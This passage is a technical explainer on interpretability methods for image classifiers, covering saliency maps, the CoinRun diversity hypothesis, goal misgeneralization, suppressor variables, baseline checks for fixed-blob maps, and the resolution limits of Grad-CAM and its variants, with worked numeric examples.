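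Bozoukov's results are selected examples, not a complete count of the features in each branch. The training data included only the ten strongest sets of activations from each photograph, so weakly activated features may be missing. Many of the synthetic pictures were abstract, and Bozoukov compared them with dataset examples from a range of activation levels. The pictures and examples agreed more often than not, but the similarity check was not part of the study.

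Skip connections call for a different choice. Although the output of a residual block is the safer layer for Grad-CAM, a single unit there may be a poor target for activation maximisation. Each residual block adds its output to the same set of channels, so if the skip connections pass their input on unchanged, the signal after L blocks is

x_L = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_L

where F₁ to F_L are the outputs of the blocks. An activation of 5 in one channel might come entirely from the first block, entirely from the last or from several together. Activation maximisation raises whichever contributions are easiest to raise, so its picture may show only one of the patterns that activate the channel.

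Voss and colleagues argue that residual blocks act partly like parallel branches, and they report that in very deep networks such as ResNet-152 the blocks typically specialise. Based on the architecture rather than measurement, they expect the combined signal to be unusually mixed, and they recommend paying close attention to the units inside the blocks. A unit inside a block is easier to interpret only if it is less mixed, and its effect may still disappear at the merge if the skip connection cancels it. Setting the unit to zero and measuring the change after the merge shows whether it matters for a given photograph.

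For studying the merged signal itself, a combination of channels found by a sparse autoencoder is usually a better target than a single channel. Running the optimisation from several noise images, while rewarding differences between the results, can also reveal a mixture of features. Similar pictures don't rule out a mixture, because the optimisation may have found the same easy pattern each time.

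## Working with a dataset that has little variety

A million photographs of tiles taken on one bench under one lamp can be less varied than a few hundred taken in different workshops. A network can only learn to tell two things apart if the training data sometimes contain one without the other. When they always occur together, the network may use either or both, and its accuracy on similar data does not show which.

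The most detailed study of how a dataset with little variety affects both saliency maps and activation visualisations is from 2020. It examined a network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game.

### The CoinRun network

In CoinRun, a character (the agent) starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps towards a coin, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. Software generates each level at random, so the layout varies a great deal, but the objects come from a small set of drawings and the coin is always at the right-hand end.

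The network takes one 64 × 64 colour picture at a time as input and has no memory of earlier ones. Two small squares in the top left corner show the agent's speed. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a value, which estimates future reward. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value is roughly the probability of reaching it, with a small discount for time. After about two billion time steps of training, the agent failed on only one level in 200.

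The CoinRun researchers started from IMPALA, an existing architecture for game-playing agents, and changed it to make it easier to interpret:

- They removed the skip connections, so that all information passes through every layer. Attributions at any layer can then account for the whole output.
- They made the pooling windows, which shrink the feature maps, the same size as the steps between them. Otherwise the gradient would have had a grid in it, like the one that strided convolutions leave.
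- They replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each window, with L2 pooling, which combines all the values and has a smoother gradient.
- They cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 and used more dense layers, in which every unit receives all the activations of the layer below.

Using fewer convolutional layers seemed to help most, because it concentrated object recognition in a single layer, the third. This makes the network unusually easy to interpret. It also has no skip connections, so the remaining difficulties are more likely to come from the data.

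The saliency maps used integrated gradients from the third convolutional layer to the value, with zero activations as the baseline. Non-negative matrix factorisation then grouped the channels into a few features, each drawn in its own colour. In a typical frame, coins had positive attributions and enemies had negative ones.

To check one of these features, the researchers edited the next layer's weights so that the buzzsaw feature no longer affected it. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed, so the feature clearly mattered. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the maps had not shown.

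### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

To see how variety affects interpretability, the researchers trained agents on fixed sets of levels, with two agents for each set size. Two of the researchers then rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents and, for the feature ratings, over the two raters.

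| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not show whether an agent's features were interpretable. Success on unseen levels was a better indicator, but not a sufficient one. With 3,000 training levels, agents completed 90% of unseen levels although only about a third of their features were interpretable.

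The dip after 100 levels is probably noise. It comes almost entirely from one agent. One rater scored 52.5% of that agent's features as interpretable, and the other scored 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% and the dip would disappear.

The researchers list two other weaknesses. The raters did not know the number of levels but could sometimes guess it, because an agent trained on few levels had a smoother graph of value over time. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative".

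The raters also expected background objects to be irrelevant, which could distort the ratings. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used background objects to memorise how much of each level remained. A faithful map of that agent would mark the background, which would be a useful warning to someone debugging it, but the map would get a low rating. Part of the rise from 20% to 84% may therefore show that the agents learned a more sensible strategy, not that the maps became more accurate.

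### The diversity hypothesis

These results led the CoinRun researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually learn interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun's game levels vary in how objects are arranged, and the layer that recognised objects was the one the researchers could interpret. The game's drawings and rules vary little. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours, and later ones seemed to contain mixtures that were hard to decipher.

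A plausible explanation for the "only if" direction is that, without variety, memorising works as well as learning a general feature, so training does not favour the general feature. The comparison of training levels supports this, though the comparison has weaknesses. The "if" direction is more doubtful, and the researchers did not expect it to hold strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task. They described the whole hypothesis as highly unproven.

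Later work is relevant to the "if" direction of the hypothesis, though it wasn't designed to test it. A summary of a master's thesis, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network that plays a maze game called Heist. The network has five convolutional layers and is modelled on the CoinRun one. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and then a gem. Training used an unlimited supply of random mazes, so the hypothesis would suggest that the network has separate features for the different objects.

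Some channels in the first layer specialised in this way, but in later layers the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, only at different strengths. When the researcher swapped the object at the end of a corridor and repeated the same moves, each channel's activations followed nearly the same course, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers tested. Sparse autoencoders, which can separate features that share channels, did not separate these.

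This doesn't refute the hypothesis. The order of the keys never varied, so a defender could argue that the data were too narrow at that level of abstraction. But a defender could argue the same about almost any result that conflicts with the hypothesis, which will be hard to test until someone can measure diversity at each level independently of the features found there.

Chance in training also affects the result. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports on vision transformers trained repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices. The paper distinguishes three patterns (aligned, inverted and unexplainable), and in one configuration three seeds produced all three. The data made some patterns more likely but did not determine which one appeared, so a strict "if and only if" rule linking data to pattern cannot be right.

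In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of CoinRun agent on only ten levels and judged them partly by whether Grad-CAM marked platform edges and collectible objects. With so few levels, an agent could use these features as landmarks in a memorised route. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of diversity, because the number of levels was the same for every agent.

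### Clouds of colour

Activation maximisation, which optimises an image to activate a unit, failed on the CoinRun network. Beyond the first layer, it produced only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger or smaller random shifts during optimisation | No noticeable improvement |
| A penalty to discourage extreme colours | A smaller area of extreme colour, but no clearer picture |
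| Other objectives, including combinations of channels | No noticeable improvement |
| Retraining with randomly generated drawings of the objects | No noticeable improvement |
| Retraining with noise added to the images | No noticeable improvement |

They also experimented briefly with adversarial training, with no more success.

Activation maximisation may fail to produce recognisable objects for CoinRun because the game requires little visual ability. Suppose a yellow pixel above a brown one occurs only in coins. A unit that detects this pair identifies coins perfectly in the game, but many meaningless images outside the game also contain the pair. Activation maximisation searches all possible images, so it can activate the unit strongly without drawing the rest of the coin.

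The failure of the random drawings is some evidence against the diversity hypothesis, since they added variety at the level where it was missing. The researchers suggest that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. Even with varied drawings, an agent might need only a few pixels to tell a coin from a buzzsaw.

Dataset examples worked much better because they come from the narrow set of images on which the network's shortcuts are reliable. The researchers ran a few thousand frames through the network, grouped the channels into features and displayed the patches that activated each feature most. Many features had an obvious theme, such as coins, buzzsaws or the left edge of a box.

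Dataset examples fail to separate things that always occur together, and they can also hide differences between positions. The researchers therefore picked out the strongest example at each position, and found that the coin feature also responded to one of the speed squares when the agent was running right at full speed. A short list of the top patches would probably have shown only coins.

What a feature appears to detect may depend on the dataset. Other researchers later repeated the analysis on levels with coins in random places, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of context. Several features had coins among their top examples, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Those examples don't establish that the features mainly detect coins, because a feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in its most extreme examples.

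### When two features always occur together

In CoinRun, a long wall stands next to the coin at the end of every level. The researchers use this to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall:

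| In view | Network with coin +1, wall +1 | Network with coin +3, wall −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

The networks agree exactly on the first two rows, which are the only ones that occur in training. Integrated gradients, with a baseline that contains neither object, would give the wall a positive attribution in one network and a negative attribution in the other. Both maps would be faithful to their networks, but it would be a mistake to conclude from either one that walls are good or bad for the agent in general. Training that penalises large weights would favour the equal split, but only if both objects were equally easy to detect.

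Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then moved it to test the missing combinations. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, a coin's presence made no discernible difference to the value. Plain-gradient maps of the value marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

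A success rate alone could have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, though the 59.13% on its own might suggest that the agent had partly learned to seek coins.

The researchers who moved the coin also ran this test on the network from the original CoinRun study. That network's maps had given the coin positive attributions, but it too ignored the coin in its new position. In maps of the altered levels, the coin generally had no positive attribution. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. Still, the original maps had described the network's response to a coin at the end of a level, the only place the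 coin appeared in the training data.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the value and the policy relied on different things. When they made the end wall permeable, the value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. A map of the value would therefore have poorly explained where the agent was going.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a large attribution without having any relation to the right answer. A suppressor variable is a feature of this kind that helps a network correct for noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is the darkness of a tile where a crack might be, and x₂ is the darkness of an empty corner of the photograph. Let z be 1 for a cracked tile and −1 for a sound one, and let η be the dimness of the lamp, which varies independently of the tile. Then

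x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The corner alone can't reveal whether the tile is cracked. But subtracting it from x₁ removes the effect of the lamp, so the score S = x₁ − x₂ = z is always right. Input times gradient, or integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, gives these attributions under a lamp with η = 3:

| Tile | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
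| Cracked | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Sound | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

On the sound tile, the corner has the attribution with the largest magnitude. Someone might conclude that a dark corner is evidence against a crack, although the two are unrelated.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible linear classifier has weights in the ratio

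w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, so keeping only the strongest attributions would keep the wrong feature.

They found that plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Tests that remove features have the same problem. In the cracked example, setting the corner to zero raises the score from 1 to 4, so a removal test would rate the corner as important.

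Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. But the tile classifier does use the corner, so a map that left it out would be less faithful. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if someone covers the corner needs to see it on the map, though it would mislead a researcher looking for signs of cracks. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods which assign importance to suppressors can't show whether a model relies on a confounder, a feature such as a watermark that, unlike a suppressor, is associated with the answer in the data.

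Methods that use the training data can make this distinction. The simplest, called the pattern method, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, S)

In the tile example, S equals z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the corner. A narrow dataset can change this result. If the dataset has only four photographs, with η = 3 and 2 for the cracked tiles and η = 1 and 0 for the sound ones, the lamp happens to be dimmer for the cracked tiles. The covariances are then 2 for x₁ and 1 for the corner, so the pattern method marks the corner as evidence. This describes the four photographs correctly but is misleading about tiles in general.

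Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to nonlinear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, first approximates the network near one input with a linear model, using LIME or a similar technique. It then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training examples. In their example, a model detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses an unaffected region to cancel noise. Ordinary maps may highlight both regions, and PatternLocal aims to leave out the second.

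PatternLocal reduced false attributions on images with artificial shapes and on brain scans with artificial lesions. But the shapes dataset had 40,000 images, far more than many hospitals or factories could collect. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough examples near the input and that the calculation can fail when data are sparse. The method is therefore least dependable on the small datasets where a false attribution would be hardest to notice.

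### The fixed blob

Narrow data can also make a useless map look accurate. Suppose each 64 × 64 photograph contains an object in a 32 × 32 box, never more than 4 pixels off centre in either direction. A fixed 32 × 32 blob in the middle of the picture, drawn without looking at the photograph or the network, always overlaps the object. A common localisation test divides the area that the marked region and the object's box share by the area they cover together, and counts a result of at least 0.5 as correct. In the worst case, the object is off by 4 pixels both ways:

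28² / (2 · 32² − 28²) = 784 / 1,264 = 0.62

The blob passes on every photograph, but it would pass on only 23% if the object were equally likely to be anywhere in the frame. An easier test, checking only whether the brightest pixel lies inside the box, would reveal much less, because a box this large contains the central pixel 94% of the time even when the object can be anywhere.

When objects are centred, a method's localisation score should be reported alongside the score of a central blob. If the method scores 95% and the blob scores 100%, the method's score is not evidence that it depends on the network. In CoinRun, the agent is always in the centre of the frame, so a central blob would cover it every time.

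A real saliency method can also produce a fixed blob. Suppose the lamp in the tile example never changes, so the corner always has a darkness of 3. Training then fixes only the combined effect of the corner's weight and the bias. All three of these classifiers give identical scores on every training photograph:

| Weight of corner | Bias | Input times gradient for corner |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −3 |
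| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | −18 | 15 |

The third would have a bright corner in every map. The map would be faithful, because changing the lamp would disrupt the classifier's output, but the corner could not explain why one tile was classified differently from another.

### A procedure for detecting the problem

The following checks start with the cheapest:

1. Average the maps for a large sample of photographs. Use this average as the map for every photograph and score it with the same test as the real maps. The average is a blob fitted to the dataset, and the real maps should do clearly better.
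2. Subtract the average from each map and look at what remains. If the remainders are faint or look like noise, the maps contain little information about individual photographs.
3. Retrain the network several times with different random seeds and compare the maps for the same photograph.
4. Test the networks on inputs that break the correlations in the training data.

Rerunning only the saliency method takes less computation than retraining the network, but stable output is only weak evidence that the data determined what the network learned. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) shows this with data from four online courses instead of images. Changing the random seed of the explanation method made little difference to the importance of each feature, and almost none on two courses, while changing the seed used to train the network made a large difference.

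Agreement between retrained networks also needs a baseline, because maps with the same bright centre will correlate whatever the photograph shows. *AtomEx* (2026) used one worth copying. It trained simplified models to imitate a vision transformer, using three seeds, and compared the regions they marked. For the baseline, it paired each map with one that another seed produced for a different image of the same class. Most regions that supported the class had a counterpart in the other seed, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.85, compared with about 0.05 for the mismatched images.

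The agreement was incomplete. For beagles, one seed had a separate region for the muzzle that another lacked, and the least accurate seed also marked specks of grass. All three models were trained to imitate the same network, so independently trained classifiers might agree less.

A similar baseline is easy to apply to ordinary maps. Let r_same be the average correlation between two networks' maps of the same photograph, and r_diff the average when the photographs are different. Then

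agreement = (r_same − r_diff) / (1 − r_diff)

If r_same is 0.80 and r_diff is 0.75, the agreement is only 0.20. If they are 0.60 and 0.10, it is 0.56, so the lower raw correlation is better evidence. The two correlations can be interpreted together:

| Same photograph | Different photographs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The maps mostly show a fixed pattern |
| High | Low | The networks use similar evidence, which may still be a shared coincidence |
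| Low | Low | The data leave open which features to use, or the maps are noisy |

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, made such comparisons on a fairly small dataset of 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They trained ten versions of each of several architectures and compared the ten maps each architecture produced for an image, then averaged those maps and compared the averages across architectures. Maps from the same architecture were typically stable, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures' predictions were about equally good.

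The study probably overestimates stability within architectures, because all ten versions started from the same features. Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the last few layers and kept the rest of each network fixed after its earlier training on other images. The study also includes an example of correlated features. The VGG networks predicted authenticity mainly from image quality, so maps of their "authenticity" score largely showed quality.

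Starting from a pretrained network can still help when data are scarce. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. A measure of how much shuffling the pixels affected plain-gradient maps was 0.003 for the network trained from scratch and 0.082 for the pretrained one. A fixed blob would score close to zero. The pretrained network's maps depended more on the image, though this doesn't show that they marked the right evidence.

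When pixel-level maps vary too much between seeds, comparing larger regions may work better. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into a 16 × 16 grid, scores each cell with Grad-CAM and correlates the scores between models trained for different purposes to locate shortcuts. For both ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, the correlations stayed stable across seeds, although individual maps can vary. This method loses detail, since a cell can contain both a crack and its shadow.

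There is less direct evidence from small industrial datasets. For example, the crack-tip maps of Talies and colleagues came from one trained network, so nobody can tell from them how much the maps would change after retraining.

### Breaking the correlation

Retrained networks can agree perfectly and still all rely on the same coincidence in their training data. Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently ran past the coin across random seeds. The problem showed up only in levels where the coin was not at the end, and training on such levels largely fixed it. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and adding more of these levels helped further.

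A few exceptions may therefore be enough, but a small percentage of a small dataset may be too few. *CoinRun* describes training on 100,000 levels, and 2% of that is 2,000. In a set of 500 tile photographs, 2% would be ten, and a network could memorise those without learning anything general from them.

The exceptions also don't have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed evidently depends on the task, so it has to be measured.

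Testing the tile classifier, whose cracked tiles all lay on a grey bench, requires photographs of both cracked and sound tiles on both grey and white benches. Suppose the logit for "cracked" averages 6 for cracked tiles on grey and −4 for sound tiles on white, the two combinations seen in training. If it averages 5 for sound tiles on grey and −3 for cracked tiles on white, changing the bench shifts it by 9 and changing the tile shifts it by only 1. The classifier then depends mainly on the bench, even if every map of the original photographs highlights the crack.

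## Explaining decisions that turn on fine details

Many image classifiers take photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and reduce them to a 7 × 7 grid by the last convolutional layer. A Grad-CAM map from that layer has 49 cells, each covering a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A detail of 10 × 10 pixels fills just under 10% of a block.

### What enlarging a map adds

Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest four cells. The enlarged map looks smooth and detailed but contains no more information than the original 49 numbers. If only one cell is active, the map shows a soft blob 64 pixels across, because the cell's value fades out over its neighbours. The blob looks the same whether the evidence was a crack in the cell's top left corner, a shadow in its bottom right corner or both.

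The brightest pixel doesn't locate a detail more precisely than its cell does. Each pixel's value is an average of cell values and can't exceed the highest of them, so the blob always peaks at the centre of a cell. A 10 × 10 detail in a random position covers such a centre only about 10% of the time. Even if the map is always brightest in the right cell, its brightest pixel will therefore usually fall beside the detail. The detail may also straddle a boundary, since its chance of fitting inside a single cell is only (23/32)², or 52%.

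A unit in the last layer of a deep network receives signals from an area much larger than its 32 × 32 block, often most of the photograph, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the evidence lay within that block.

### Bright cells that the network did not use

Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong cell. Averaging the gradient into a single weight per channel causes errors in early layers, and can also cause them at the last convolutional layer if the next layer has a separate weight for each position.

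Suppose a channel detects dark lines on a 2 × 2 grid. Every tile has a dark rim in the same place, so the network has learned to ignore lines there. The channel's gradients sum to 6 over the four cells, so their average is 1.5.

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Rim | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Two blank positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

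Grad-CAM is brightest at the rim, which has no effect on the logit. The last column is Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

L = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position.

HiResCAM is provably exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In that case, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and the gradient with respect to each activation is its weight. Each cell of the HiResCAM map is therefore part of the sum that produces the logit. In the example, the cells add up to 12, which is the logit without its bias.

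In many networks, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. These networks, which include the tile classifier and ResNet-50, average each channel over all positions before their one fully connected layer. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers.

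Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often produced bigger and rounder highlights than HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of everyday scenes, but sometimes it highlighted less. In one example, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. A tidy highlight around the right object may therefore be a product of Grad-CAM's averaging. HiResCAM is short for "High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping", but its maps have only as many cells as Grad-CAM's at the same layer, so they can't locate a detail within a cell.

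### Noise in pixel-level maps

Gradients with respect to the pixels avoid the problem of cell size, but they are noisy. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured this noise by using a Fourier transform to split saliency maps into frequencies. Maps from gradients contained more high frequencies, which are variations over short distances, than maps from methods that only mask parts of the input and record the output.

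In ResNet-50, the noise rose sharply at max-pooling layers. During backpropagation, max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest activation in each window. If a gradient of 8 reaches a 2 × 2 window, max pooling returns 8, 0, 0 and 0, while average pooling returns 2 to each position. An untrained ResNet-50 had similar noise, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it. Strided convolutions, which leave a grid pattern in the gradient, also contributed to the noise.

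Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the high frequencies in gradients carried information by using gradients to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output. Gradients without the high frequencies predicted almost as well as the originals, and better than shuffled or random ones. The researchers concluded that the high frequencies were mostly noise.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each combination of network and saliency method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the best insertion-deletion score. They then scored the maps on another 1,280 photographs. The results for ResNet-50 were:

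| Method | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. RISE, which masks many random parts of an image, scored highest but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad.

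Filtering helped most methods, though not VarGrad, and the effect was weaker on a vision transformer. The cut-off was also tuned to the same score reported in the table. A second measure of faithfulness hardly changed, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to that measure's bias towards high frequencies.

For fine details, the bigger concern is that the filter may remove the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. One cycle spans about 22 pixels, so the map can't show anything much narrower than 11 pixels. This may suit ImageNet, where the object often fills much of the frame, but a crack one pixel wide would become a broad, faint band, much like the blob from a coarse map. The cut-off for a crack detector should therefore be chosen using photographs in which the answer depends on cracks.

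### Multiplying coarse and fine maps

Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two kinds of map in Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The combined map is sharp and differs between classes. But its fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on the network's weights, so they are poor evidence of which details the network used.

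In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) instead multiply maps from different layers, a method they call RefineCAM. Maps from an early layer are detailed but noisy and less specific to the class. For a 224 × 224 input, they may have 56 × 56 positions, each covering 4 × 4 pixels. RefineCAM enlarges the maps from an early layer and all the chosen later ones to the size of the photograph before multiplying them, so only pixels that are bright in every map stay bright.

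Suppose the early map gives 0.9 to a crack, a scratch next to it and a distant edge. The late map gives 0.8 to the cell that contains the crack and the scratch, and 0.1 to the edge. Multiplying the maps gives 0.72 for both the crack and the scratch, and 0.09 for the edge. RefineCAM therefore suppresses the distant edge, but the result doesn't show whether the network used the crack or the scratch. RefineCAM also can't restore a detail that one of the maps missed.

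Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a score that combines a removal test with measures of how compact and consistent the map is. RefineCAM raised the score for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, at the earliest chosen layer from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On the transformer Swin-Tiny, it lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.07. Multiplying maps tends to make them more compact, which directly raises the score, so the gains overstate the improvement in faithfulness.

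### What separates two similar classes

Even a perfectly sharp saliency map can miss the decisive detail if it explains the wrong output. Suppose two species of bird have the same plumage, which adds 8 to both logits, and the beak adds 1 to the first species' logit only. A map of the first species' logit would mostly highlight the plumage, even though only the beak distinguishes the two species.

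| Output explained | Plumage | Beak | Beak's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first bird | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Logit of the second bird | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| First logit minus second | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The map for the first bird is faithful, because the plumage is most of the reason the network classified the image as this bird rather than, say, a truck. But it is nearly the same as the map for the second bird, and it makes the beak look unimportant. A contrastive map, which explains the difference between the two birds' logits, shows only the beak. This difference is a natural target because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the difference is 1, so the first bird is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. Without the beak, they would be equally likely.

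For plain signed gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, the contrastive map is one class's map minus the other's. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the final ReLU. The subtraction must also come before any rescaling for display. If the plumage added 8 to the first bird's score and 6 to the second's, it would contribute 2 to the difference, twice as much as the beak. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 before subtracting would give the plumage 1 − 1 = 0 and hide its contribution.

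*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions people use saliency maps to answer by whether they name an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group of classes. The table gives a simple target for each kind of question.

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a husky? | Husky logit |
| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Husky logit minus shih-tzu logit |
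| Why a husky and not another dog? | Husky logit minus the average for other breeds |
| Why a dog? | Average logit of all breeds |
| Why a dog and not a cat? | Average for dogs minus average for cats |

Ordinary maps answer only the first question, yet people often use them to answer the second. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much the maps differ between classes. For each photograph, they computed one map for the network's first choice and one for its second, and measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. The results on ImageNet were:

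| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Most of the methods that passed on DenseNet did so because of the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues used the network's last convolution, which supplies only 32 of the 1,920 concatenated channels that reach the classifier. When they used the normalisation layer after the merge, which carries all the evidence, only Score-CAM and CASE passed.

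Two maps can overlap heavily and both be right. The brightest 5% of a 224 × 224 map is about 2,500 pixels, or the area of about two and a half cells in a 7 × 7 grid. If two birds differ only in the beak, and the beak shares a cell with the plumage of the head, both maps may correctly highlight that cell. A small overlap doesn't show that either map is right, since two random maps would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels.

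CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. This differs slightly from subtracting one logit from another. Suppose the gradient for the first bird is 8 for plumage and 1 for the beak, and the average gradient for the confused classes is 6 and 0. Subtraction leaves 2 and 1, but CASE removes the plumage direction completely and leaves 0 and 1, which hides the fact that the plumage also favoured the first bird. A CASE map is good for finding features unique to a class, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the decision.

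Williamson and colleagues also hid the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ResNet, it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG, CASE's drop of 0.132 was significantly smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. They point out that hiding shared features can lower confidence more than hiding distinctive ones. In the bird example, hiding the plumage would remove 8 of the logit's 9 points, even though the plumage does not help anyone tell the two birds apart.

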